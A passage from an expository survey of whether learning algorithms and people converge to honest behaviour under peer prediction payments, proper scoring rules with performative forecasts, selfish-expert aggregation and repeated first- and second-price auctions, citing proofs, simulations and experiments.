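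Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size satisfies these conditions. Follow the leader, which always picks the option with the highest total, also satisfies them, even though it can have high regret in other games. The conditions do not cover algorithms that change their rule over time, such as those that gradually explore less.

The theorem is that, with probability 1, any two such learners end up either both truthful or both flipping, even if they use different rules. (The published version needed an extra condition, explained below.) The proof uses two features of the payments. First, each deduction for always reporting 1 cancels the bonus from the previous photo, so the total payoff of that option always stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always reporting 0. Second, the payoffs of truth-telling and flipping add up to zero on every photo, so if truth-telling has a total of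 40, flipping has −40. The proof therefore only has to track two numbers, Alice's total for truth-telling and Bob's.

The first step of the proof shows that the learner can't end up choosing constant labels almost all the time. If either truth-telling or flipping has a total of zero or more, no option has a higher total, so the learner chooses it at least a quarter of the time.

The next step is to show that Alice and Bob can't keep using opposite strategies forever. Suppose truth-telling has a total of 60 for Alice and flipping has a total of 60 for Bob. Alice then usually tells the truth and Bob usually flips, so each loses about 0.3 per photo. After roughly 200 photos, both leads are gone.

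The third step relies on a lucky streak once the learners are no longer strongly opposed. If both tell the truth and their signals match on every photo while alternating between 0 and 1, each gains a full point per photo. A streak of any given length has some fixed chance of happening. Since the learners keep escaping from strong opposition, they have unlimited opportunities for such a streak, and eventually both build up a large lead for the same option, either truth-telling or flipping.

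In the last step, both learners usually tell the truth, and each gains about 0.3 per photo from doing so. This makes them even more likely to tell the truth, so the lead tends to grow. They could lose it through bad luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the size of the lead. If they do lose it, the earlier steps apply again, so they eventually build a lead that lasts.

The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. With the probabilities in the example, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a sufficiently lucky streak is below 10^−14,000. Learners don't need such an unlikely streak, because the payments push them further in whichever direction they both lean.

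The theorem does not favour truth-telling over flipping. The learners begin with no preference between the two, and reversing every label leaves the payments unchanged after the first photo. In the example, where both signals are equally common, they end up flipping exactly half the time. An operator who knows that one signal is more common can detect the flip by checking which label appears more often, but that doesn't work in this example. Starting both learners with a large lead for truth-telling would help, because the last step of the proof would then apply immediately.

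### A corrected theorem

Sergey Alexeev identified an error in the convergence claim of the 2022 version of the theorem. Feng and colleagues define convergence to mean that each learner eventually chooses the same option every time. Having the probability of choosing anything else approach zero isn't enough, because a learner could still choose other options infinitely often.

Suppose a learner with a lead of x strays with probability 1/x. Its lead grows by about 0.3 per photo, so after t photos the probability of straying is about 1/(0.3t). The learner then strays about 2.3 times on average between photos 1,000 and 2,000, and about as often each time the number of photos doubles again. If it instead strayed with probability 1/x², it would stray only about 0.01 times on average after photo 1,000.

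The revised theorem therefore requires the chance of straying to fall fast enough as the lead grows that its sum over all possible leads is finite. Multiplicative weights meets this condition because its chance of straying falls exponentially, and follow the leader meets it because it never strays once it has a lead. Learners that add random noise to the totals also meet it if the noise has a finite average size. Without the condition, the proof still shows that both learners' probabilities of choosing the same informative option approach 1, which may be enough in practice.

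The paper's simulations had a separate problem. The listed signal probabilities were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The code used 0.4 for both learners seeing 0 and 0.2 for each of the other three combinations. This violates the paper's assumption that either kind of agreement is more likely than either kind of disagreement. Truth-telling would still have earned both learners about 0.08 per photo, so the incentive still favored it. But the plotted measure also counted runs in which both learners settled on the same constant label. The revised paper keeps the original figures as illustrations and states that they do not verify the theorem.

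The corrected result covers two reporters, two possible signals, and independent tasks with the same signal probabilities. With more reporters, it applies to separate pairs, and some pairs may end up reporting truthfully while others report the opposite of their signals. Feng and colleagues leave open whether any mechanism makes learners converge to truthful reporting with more than two signals, and what happens when learners change their learning rules over time.

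The theorem also assumes that reporters see nothing about an item except the intended signal. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which designs payments for rankings, discusses "cheap signals", such as authors' institutions, which reviewers can use to rank papers instead of judging their quality. Correlated Agreement would also reward reports based on cheap signals. If Alice and Bob could both see an irrelevant feature present in half the photos, labelling by that feature would earn each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per photo, compared with 0.3 for honest labels.

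### Which mechanisms attract a learning population

Before this theorem, *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) compared several mechanisms numerically. Replicator dynamics describe a large population in which strategies that earn more than average spread at a rate proportional to their advantage. They are a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Shnayder and colleagues measured the basin of attraction of truth-telling, the set of starting mixtures of strategies from which the whole population becomes truthful.

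The simplest mechanism pays reporters for matching each other. With the signal probabilities used above, two truthful reporters match 80% of the time, while a truthful reporter and one who always reports 1 match 50% of the time. In a population of only these two types, truth-telling spreads only if more than 62.5% of reporters start out truthful. Under Correlated Agreement, it spreads from any positive share, because truthful reporters gain from meeting each other and those who always report 1 earn nothing.

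Shnayder and colleagues found that early mechanisms were often unstable in this sense. Under Miller and colleagues' scheme, the population moved toward constant reports from many starting points. A later design by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings pays less when everyone gives the same report, so that doing so is no longer an equilibrium, but populations still ended up very close to it. A mechanism that compares a report's frequency among peers with its frequency in the whole population worked well with unlimited peers per task. Even with 16 peers, though, constant reports could take over if enough people began with them.

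With more than two signals, a small change in the payment rule can matter a lot. In one of the paper's examples, graders use a scale of 0, 1 and 2, and often confuse 0 with 1. One extension of Correlated Agreement rewards only exact matches. Under this rule, each grader earns about 0.179 per task if everyone is truthful, and a lone grader who merges the two lowest grades, reporting 0 for both, earns about 0.176. But if everyone merges them, each earns about 0.235. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, but in a population containing only these two strategies, merging takes over once about 5% of graders do it.

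Another extension also rewards pairs of grades that tend to occur together, such as 0 and 1. Truth-telling and merging then earn the same. Shnayder and colleagues broke this tie by adding a tiny penalty for strategies that use the signal but misreport it, on the grounds that truth-telling is simpler. This penalty moved the population towards truth-telling in their calculations; the mechanism's payments alone would not have moved it in either direction.

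They also tested the mechanisms on signal probabilities estimated from 325,523 peer assessments in 17 online courses. They tried 100 random starting mixtures for each of 104 grading questions. The extension that rewards related grades was among the most robust mechanisms, while the robustness of the version that rewards only exact matches varied widely from question to question.

These results exclude strategies that only swap the names of the signals, which Shnayder and colleagues consider unnatural. With two signals and no one swapping them, they found that the population converges to truth-telling from any starting mixture that includes it. If some people do swap the signals, the population converges to truth-telling only when truth-tellers initially outnumber them. The estimated probabilities also come from students' reports, because nobody could observe the students' real opinions.

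People playing for money have also moved away from honest reporting. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), groups of three online workers played 20 rounds of a peer prediction game with payments based on Jurca and Faltings's design. Each player privately received either M&M's or another candy and reported which. The game paid 1.50 a round when everyone always reported M&M's, and an average of 0.91 when everyone reported honestly. The share of groups that had settled on always reporting M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of groups settled on honesty.

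Another version, with four players, paid 0.15 each when all of them always gave the same report and an average of 0.50 when they were honest, but no group converged to honesty there either. When players instead received 0.90 whatever they reported, two-thirds were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that the peer prediction payments may have encouraged players to look for strategies they would otherwise not have considered. However, the players with flat pay played alone and did not see other people's reports, so the comparison isn't perfect. The experiment did not test Correlated Agreement.

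Standard mechanisms also make honesty optimal only for reporters who care about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that honesty may stop being an equilibrium if reporters' benefits are not proportional to their scores, as when an employer pays a bonus only above some threshold. It proposes mechanisms in which, for any threshold, honesty gives a reporter at least as good a chance of exceeding it as deviating does. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proves a similar property for rankings, under assumptions about how reporters' opinions are related. Both guarantees compare honesty with deviations from it and do not address whether learners that start with another strategy would become honest.

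### Stability near the truth in Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, offer a proof that learning language models that judge another model's answers converge to truthful reports. A report is truthful here if it gives the model's own judgement, even if that judgement is wrong. They also report accuracy gains on question-answering tests.

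Each judge labels a batch of answers correct or incorrect. The mechanism splits the batch into two halves and, for each pair of judges, counts how often each combination of labels occurs in each half. It then computes the determinant of each half's table of counts, which is the number of answers both judges call correct times the number both call incorrect, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. For each peer, a judge receives a payment equal to the product of the two determinants.

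If two judges agree on every answer, marking two correct and two incorrect in each half, both determinants are 4 and the payment, which is their product, is 16. A judge who calls everything correct makes both determinants zero and earns nothing. But if one judge flips every label, both determinants become −4 and the payment is still 16.

With a and b defined as for Alice and Bob, the expected payment is proportional to a²b². No strategy earns more than truth-telling, whatever the peers do, so truth-telling is weakly dominant. But flipping always earns the same as truth-telling, even when everyone else is truthful. Under Correlated Agreement, by contrast, someone who flips alone loses 0.3 per photo on average.

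The convergence theorem concerns judges that repeatedly adjust their label probabilities in the direction that raises their expected payment, in steps that shrink over time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges' strategies converge in the last iterate to the game's "unique" Nash equilibrium. Their analysis assumes that payoffs are concave near a truthful reference policy and keeps every judge's policy within a neighbourhood of that reference. They suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned to be truthful. The theorem therefore shows at most that judges who start near the truth will settle there, not that the payments would bring judges to the truth from elsewhere.

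The equilibrium also can't be unique in the full game. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, in their proof that truth-telling is dominant, that flipped reports earn the same payment. If all the judges flip their reports, no single judge can gain by changing, so that is an equilibrium too. Random labelling by every judge is also an equilibrium, because each judge then expects to earn zero whatever it does. Uniqueness could hold only within a neighbourhood small enough to exclude these cases.

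Even near truthful reporting, the payments violate the concavity assumption. Suppose a judge reports its own judgement with the same probability on every answer, while its peers' strategies are fixed and informative.

| Chance of reporting its own judgement | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The payment at 75% is only a quarter of the maximum, whereas a concave payoff would put it at least halfway between the payments at 50% and 100%. The payoff is convex everywhere, even when the judge is close to the truth. The proof also requires the judges' combined payoff gradients to pull them back towards equilibrium with a certain minimum strength. Chen and colleagues assert this property without deriving it, and it would not follow even if each judge's own payoff were concave.

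Truth-telling is still stable because becoming more truthful raises a judge's payment if it already reports its own judgement more than half the time and at least one peer is informative. A judge that follows the gradient then moves towards the truth. One that starts out truthful only 40% of the time moves towards flipping its labels instead, even if all its peers are truthful. Correlated Agreement would move the same judge towards the truth, because each label it flipped would lower its payment when its peers are truthful.

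## Proofs about scoring rules with learning forecasters

When forecasts are scored against the actual outcome of an event, the learner's starting point matters much less than it does in peer prediction. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast q, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), has a single minimum at the true probability p, and the penalty rises as q moves away from p in either direction. Gradient steps, which change the forecast in the direction that lowers the penalty and in proportion to the slope, therefore lead to p from any start. At a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the error, so a forecast of 0.2 for an event with probability 0.7 comes within 0.01 of the true probability after 18 steps.

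In practice the forecaster sees outcomes, not p. After an outcome Y, the slope of the penalty is 2(q − Y), which averages 2(q − p), so the steps point toward p on average. With a fixed step size, the forecast keeps fluctuating around p. If the step after the t-th event has size 1/(2t), the forecast is exactly the frequency observed so far, which converges to p. Gradient steps use the formula for the score, so they avoid the noisy comparisons that make trial and error slow.

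A neural network complicates this because many cases share the same parameters. The penalty can have several local minima as a function of the parameters, even though it has only one as a function of the forecast. A small network may also be unable to match the probability of every case. Suppose two equally common kinds of case have probabilities 0.1 and 0.6, but the network's forecast for the second kind is always twice its forecast for the first. The best forecasts are then 0.26 and 0.52 under the Brier score, and 0.25 and 0.50 under the logarithmic score. Both scores are strictly proper, but they lead to different forecasts, none of which matches the true probability.

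### A forecast that changes the event

These results assume that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring rules. The assumption fails if, for example, a shop publishes the probability q that a product will sell out, and a high q makes customers rush to buy. The product might then sell out with probability 0.2 + 0.6q.

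| Forecast | Actual probability | Error | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected penalty. Even so, a shop that repeatedly retrains its forecast on observed outcomes approaches 0.5. If it starts at 0.9, the product sells out 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.74. The one after that is 0.644, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.502.

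A training method that descends the expected penalty itself ends up somewhere else. The penalty is 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q², which peaks at 0.5, so the slightest deviation sends the forecast towards 0 or 1. At either end it is wrong by 0.2. The slope of this penalty is

2(q − f) + 0.6(1 − 2q),

where f is the actual probability. The part 2(q − f) pulls the forecast towards accuracy and is all that retraining responds to. The rest reflects the forecast's influence, and favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable. At q = 0.6, the accuracy part is 0.08, which would lower the forecast, but the influence part is −0.12, so the forecast rises.

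Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave general names to these two destinations in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss after accounting for its influence on outcomes. They proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if this influence is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. For the Brier score, it is weak enough if changing the forecast always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. In the shop's case, the probability changes by 0.6 times as much as the forecast, so each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 0.6.

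Retraining can fail to converge when the forecast has a stronger influence on the outcome. If forecasting congestion with probability q keeps enough drivers away that the road is congested with probability 1 − q, retraining from a forecast of 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Fitting the forecast to all the data collected so far would reach 0.5 in two rounds and stay there. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) studies retraining for neural networks, assuming that the data depend on a network's parameters only through its predictions.

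When forecasts influence the event less, they become exaggerated rather than extreme. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, a forecast of q makes the event's probability 0.48 + 0.2q. The stable forecast is 0.6, but the optimal forecast is about 0.63, which makes the event's probability about 0.61.

Which outcome is better depends on the purpose of the forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, argue that stable predictions can be far from optimal for a decision-maker who wants low losses, and develop algorithms that minimize the loss directly. But the stable forecast is better for a customer who wants to know whether the product will sell out.

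### Which learning procedures lead to honest forecasts

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They found that honesty depends on whether the learning procedure holds the event's probability fixed while improving the forecast. Their analysis gives the following results for the shop.

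| Learning procedure | Where the forecast ends |
|---|---|
| Retraining on observed outcomes | 0.5 |
| Gradient steps on the score of each observed outcome | 0.5 |
| No-regret learning, with outcomes held fixed | 0.5 |
| Prediction market with many small traders | Close to 0.5 |
| Policy gradient on the scores of sampled forecasts | 0 or 1 |
| Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each forecast | 0 or 1 |

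Gradient steps and policy gradient can use the same scoring rule and data. A gradient step computes how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the outcome that occurred. Policy gradient compares the scores of forecasts the model made, each of which had its own effect on the outcome. It therefore rewards forecasts of 0.6 more than forecasts of 0.5, although the average advantage is only 0.002 and the method is slow to reach forecasts it rarely samples.

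The no-regret result depends on the same distinction. When a shop always forecasts 1, the product sells out 80% of the time and the average penalty is 0.20. A forecast of 0.8 would have had an average penalty of 0.16 on those same outcomes, so the regret is 0.04 per round. Always forecasting 0.5 has a higher penalty, 0.25, but no regret, because the product then sells out half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret against a forecaster who knows the event's probability but not its outcome. They proved that, under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error of the forecasts does. If regret instead counted how a different forecast would have changed the event, only forecasters that approached the performative optimum would have no regret.

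In the market model, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, so a small trader has little influence to exploit. With the shop's numbers and the Brier score, a trader with 1% of the weight misstates the probability by at most 0.003 in equilibrium. A large trader can still distort the market's forecast.

A developer could also reintroduce the incentive by accident, by searching over training methods and keeping whichever has the best total score. This search will favour methods that exploit their influence, even if each one uses only honest gradient steps within a run. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that training may not converge, and that on new questions a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

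Honest forecasts can cause harm. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers withdraw money in response. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all prove accurate. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it, so the starting forecast can make a run likely even though the procedure doesn't favour either outcome.

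Changing the scoring rule is only a partial remedy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with two outcomes and bounded influence, a proper score can keep the optimal forecast's error below any chosen level. Their construction makes the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, like e^(Kq). In the shop's case the remaining error is 0.6/K, so an error of 0.01 requires K = 60. A small misreport near 2/3 then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much as one near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every score with such a guarantee has similarly uneven stakes, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

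In simulations of five-outcome forecasts under the Brier score, with 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, the distance between the optimal forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors.

### Forecasters competing for influence

Forecasters may also care about their standing relative to others. A website that combines election polls, for example, can learn which pollsters to trust by raising the weight of those with good records. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied experts who choose their reports to gain weight. In their model, the aggregator multiplies each expert's weight after every event by a factor that depends on the expert's report q and the outcome Y. Honesty maximizes an expert's expected weight exactly when this factor is a proper scoring rule. The standard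 factor for squared error, 1 − η(q − Y)², is a proper scoring rule. Groups of experts cannot raise their total expected weight by colluding, because that total is the sum of what each member maximizes alone.

The standard factor for absolute error, 1 − η|q − Y|, rewards exaggeration. An expert who believes the event has probability 0.49 reports 0. If another expert is certain that the event will happen, the two experts' average belief is about 0.75, but the aggregator receives reports of 0 and 1 and has to break a tie.

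Exaggeration can greatly increase the aggregator's losses. Suppose one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the aggregator must predict yes or no and is wrong every time. One of the experts is wrong in at most half the rounds. If that expert's belief was close to 0.5 in the rounds it got wrong and exactly right in the rest, its true absolute loss averages about 0.25, a quarter of the aggregator's. With honest experts, the same algorithm's loss is at most about twice the best expert's in the long run.

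Roughgarden and Schrijvers found truthful factors that reduce the worst case from four times the best expert's loss to about 3.4 times, or 2.62 times if the aggregator may randomize. They also proved that, for absolute loss, no algorithm in a broad class can have vanishing regret against selfish experts, whether or not it is truthful. Two experts illustrate the problem for truthful algorithms. The first always reports 0.5, and the second alternates between being completely right and completely wrong. Both have an average absolute loss of 0.5, but a symmetric, strictly proper score must favour the first, because otherwise people who believe 0.5 would have no reason to report it. The aggregator therefore trusts the first expert too much, and in the worst case that expert starts making confident mistakes.

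The truthful rules may do better on typical data. In their simulation with ten experts whose accuracy varied over time, the truthful rules' losses were within about 2% of the best expert's after 10,000 rounds, while the standard rule's loss was 15–20% higher than the best expert's.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts usually care about their share of the total weight. In that case, even the squared-error rule can fail to make honest reporting optimal. Suppose three experts have equal weight, two report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose weight, so the same amount of weight gives the third expert a larger share. With a step size of 0.3, its best report is about 0.52 rather than 0.5.

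Their remedy treats the shares as money that experts bet against each other. The update is

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average is weighted by the current shares. The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, and an expert's new share falls in direct proportion to its own loss. With a proper loss, honesty therefore maximizes the expected share in the next round, whatever the others report. Regret over T rounds with K experts is at most 2√(T ln K), or about 0.03 a round for ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

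The incentive may still be too weak for experts who learn by trial and error. With those numbers and equal shares, misreporting by 0.1 lowers an expert's expected share by only about 0.000014.

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. Its regret was almost the same as that of a similar update that isn't truthful, but both were run on the same reports, so the test did not measure any benefit from greater honesty. If the aggregator sees only the report of the expert it chooses, their truthful version has a weaker guarantee, with regret of order T^(2/3). *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proved that, among algorithms that update the shares directly, the truthful ones are exactly those that amount to a betting scheme of this kind.

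Requiring truthfulness can also rule out faster learning. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) combines language models' predictions by multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then rescaling. With ten models and equal starting weights, total regret never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3, over any number of rounds. But this guarantee assumes the models are not strategic. If a model with little weight believes an outcome has probability 0.7 while the others report 0.5, it would maximize its expected weight by reporting 1.

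Freeman and colleagues' update is truthful only for experts who care about the next round and no further. Experts who look further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though only slightly in their examples. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first no-regret method that makes honesty strictly best for such experts. For every past event, the method picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of its loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and repeats all the random draws before the next round. Misreporting raises an expert's expected loss and therefore its chance of getting a penalty point.

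Only one expert can receive a point for each event, because separate draws for each expert would depend on the same outcome and break exact truthfulness. This discards most of the information about who forecast well. With N experts and T rounds, regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(T ln N) when experts are honest. For 100 experts, the first is about five times the second. The proof also assumes that each expert regards different rounds as independent. That would not hold for forecasts of elections in neighbouring states, because one polling error can affect them all.

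## Repeated auctions observed in simulations, laboratories and advertising markets

Multiplicative weights uses what every possible bid would have earned, but many bidding programs receive only the result of the bid they made. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated programs with this limited feedback and got nearly the reverse of what Kolumbus and Nisan had proved. Second-price auctions became fully competitive, while first-price auctions sold the item for about a quarter of its value.

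### Q-learning bidders

The programs use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-term value of each bid b. After bidding b and earning r, a program replaces that estimate with

(1 − α)Q(b) + α(r + γ max Q),

where max Q is the highest current estimate for any bid. The number α, here 0.05, controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ, here 0.99, controls how much future profits count. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. With a small probability, which starts at 2.5% and shrinks towards zero, it picks a bid at random. The estimates start higher than any bid could really earn, so the program tries many bids before it settles on one.

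Two of these programs compete for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If both bid 0.95, neither can gain by changing its bid in a first-price or a second-price auction. Both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction, because outbidding the rival with 0.95 would earn the same as sharing the wins at 0.90. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. At the end, second-price revenue averaged 0.95 and did not vary between runs, while first-price revenue averaged 0.24 and varied widely.

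Prices this low are possible because the programs have high regret. Two programs that both bid 0.25 win half the time and earn 0.375 per auction on average. Against a rival that always bids 0.25, a constant bid of 0.30 would earn 0.70. A no-regret learner could not forgo that much profit for long, so the theorems about no-regret bidders don't apply here.

### How first-price bids stay low

Suppose both programs bid 0.30, which earns each of them 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches. Its rival now earns nothing, starts trying other bids and may eventually settle on 0.35 too. Each then earns 0.325, less than at 0.30. A program doesn't update its estimate for a bid it isn't using, so the estimate for 0.30 still reflects the time when the rival also bid 0.30, and both programs tend to drift back to 0.30.

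In a second-price auction, the winning program pays its rival's bid however high its own bid is, so it has no reason to bid less. The rival has to raise its bid to start winning again, and bids climb to 0.95. In a first-price auction, the winner earns more by lowering its bid to just above the rival's.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against several others, including the possibility that second-price auctions are easier to learn because they have a dominant strategy and first-price auctions don't. They set the price to a weighted average of the two bids, which leaves no dominant strategy. The programs still became competitive every time as long as the lower bid had nearly all the weight. The share of competitive runs fell gradually as the winner's own bid counted for more.

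The low bids in first-price auctions don't seem to arise because random experiments rarely find a profitable bid. If both programs bid 0.35, any higher bid is more profitable under second-price rules, but only bids up to 0.65 are under first-price rules. Restricting experiments to neighbouring bids removed most of this difference but barely changed the results. The pattern also held when both programs started at 0.40 and explored more, with second-price bids rising again and first-price bids staying low. Only an artificial push towards lower bids made second-price auctions uncompetitive too, which supports the idea that the winner's incentive to lower its bid explains the difference between the two formats.

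When the programs kept making a random bid once in every thousand auctions, for 100 million auctions, they still spent most of their time at low first-price bids, moving between several levels. The low bids were therefore also not simply a result of exploration ending too soon. The programs rarely reached the most profitable level, 0.05, because a bid that low almost never wins while the rival is still experimenting. They found that level more often when Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amount to staying out of the auction.

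Changing the rules to reveal the highest rival bid after each auction restored competition. The programs could then update the estimate for every bid at once. When the rival moves to 0.35, for example, the estimate for 0.30 falls because that bid would now lose. In 500 simulations with this feedback, first-price bids ended up close to 0.90. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that more sophisticated programs, which store recent bids, might use the same information to collude.

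### Comparison with multiplicative weights

| Bidders | Competitive price | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, values 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.27 |
| Q-learning from own payoffs, both values 1 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Q-learning with rival's bid revealed, both values 1 | 0.90–0.95 | About 0.90 | Not tested |

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. In first-price auctions, the outcome depends on the information the algorithm uses. Multiplicative weights uses the payoff that every bid would have earned, and Q-learning becomes competitive once it uses those payoffs too.

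In the second-price column, the differences in results come more from the bidders' values than from the algorithms. When both bidders value the item at 1 and bids stop at 0.95, a program that keeps losing can always earn something by bidding 0.95. A bidder with value 0.5 whose rival bids above 0.5 has no profitable bid, and all its bids up to 0.5 earn zero. Q-learning programs with unequal values would also face bids that earn the same amount, but Banchio and Skrzypacz left that case for later work.

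Their other variations changed the amount of competition. With a third bidder, low first-price bids were harder to sustain, but they returned when γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999. A reserve price of 0.2 eliminated the lowest bids but otherwise changed the pattern little. When each auction included an outside bid drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been best for them jointly.

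### Other algorithms and settings

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) tested whether such findings hold when many features change at once. The experiments vary the number of bidders, the reserve price, the exploration method and other settings in combination, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial. They cover Q-learning, contextual bandits (programs that predict each bid's payoff from observed features of the auction) and budget pacing. The middle column of the table gives the difference in revenue between high and low numbers of bidders, as a share of average revenue. These figures come from the paper's March 2026 version.

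| Bidding method | Effect of more bidders | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, related values | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandits | Up to 29% | Second-price |
| Budget pacing | 18–27% | First-price |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a gap between 0.95 and 0.24. This may be partly because Rawat averages over many settings, and some of these, such as more bidders and full feedback, raised first-price bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's own simulations. Rawat's runs are also shorter. The large gap evidently depends on particular settings, and Rawat finds that the amount of competition affects revenue much more than details such as the learning rate.

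Researchers disagree about whether to call these low bids collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs have no memory of earlier auctions beyond their estimates, so they cannot deliberately punish a rival for bidding high. Rawat uses the neutral term "bid suppression" and cites a distinction by Emilio Calvano and colleagues between genuine and spurious collusion. Genuine collusion is sustained by learned punishments, while spurious collusion arises because programs explore too little to find a better action. However, in a 2025 proof that Rawat also cites, Bertrand and colleagues show that Q-learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by repeating an action that went well and changing one that went badly.

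### People in second-price auctions

Human bidders also fail to learn truthful bidding in second-price auctions, but they err in the other direction, by bidding too high. In the experiments in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987), prices in second-price auctions stayed above the theory's predictions. In English auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left, the theory predicted prices accurately after a brief period of learning.

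Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, measured how often people bid truthfully, meaning within five cents of their value. Students at the University of Houston received a new random value between $0 and $28.30 in each round and competed in groups of five or ten. After every auction they saw all the bids and the bidders' values, which is more feedback than most advertisers get. They kept their profits, and anyone who lost more than a $10 starting balance had to leave.

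| Second-price bids | Five bidders | Ten bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Below value | 6% | 10% |
| Equal to value | 27% | 33% |
| Above value | 67% | 58% |

Only two of 21 subjects ended a series with five or more exactly truthful bids in a row. Losing money didn't lead subjects to bid truthfully for the rest of a session. On average they bid about a dollar above their value, roughly the same amount whether the value was low or high. This rules out the explanation that people with low values bid high out of rivalry, because they would then have overbid by more than people with high values.

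Kagel and Levin attribute the overbidding to weak feedback. With five bidders, the winner lost money in about 25% of auctions, so any given bidder lost money in only about 5%. The rest of the time, overbidding either made no difference or seemed to have worked.

The penalty for overbidding is small. Using their numbers, suppose someone with a value of $20 bids $21 against four truthful rivals. The extra dollar matters only if the highest rival bid falls between $20 and $21, which happens about 5% of the time, and the average loss is then about 50 cents. Overbidding by a dollar therefore costs about three cents per auction, compared with an expected profit of about a dollar from bidding truthfully.

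In the English version of the experiment, the price rose in small steps and anyone who dropped out could not return. EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* explains that people make fewer mistakes in this format because they can compare the current price with their value and see that they would lose money by winning above it. In a sealed-bid auction, they have to imagine the one case in which bidding an extra dollar above their value changes the outcome.

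*Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* reports that people who have already taken part in second-price auctions still overbid in them, but that they bid closer to their values after experience of an English auction. *Obviousness around the clock*, which repeats a later comparison of the two formats, also finds that feedback systematically affects mistakes. In *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024) distinguish failure to understand that truthful bidding is optimal from motives that involve other people, such as spite.

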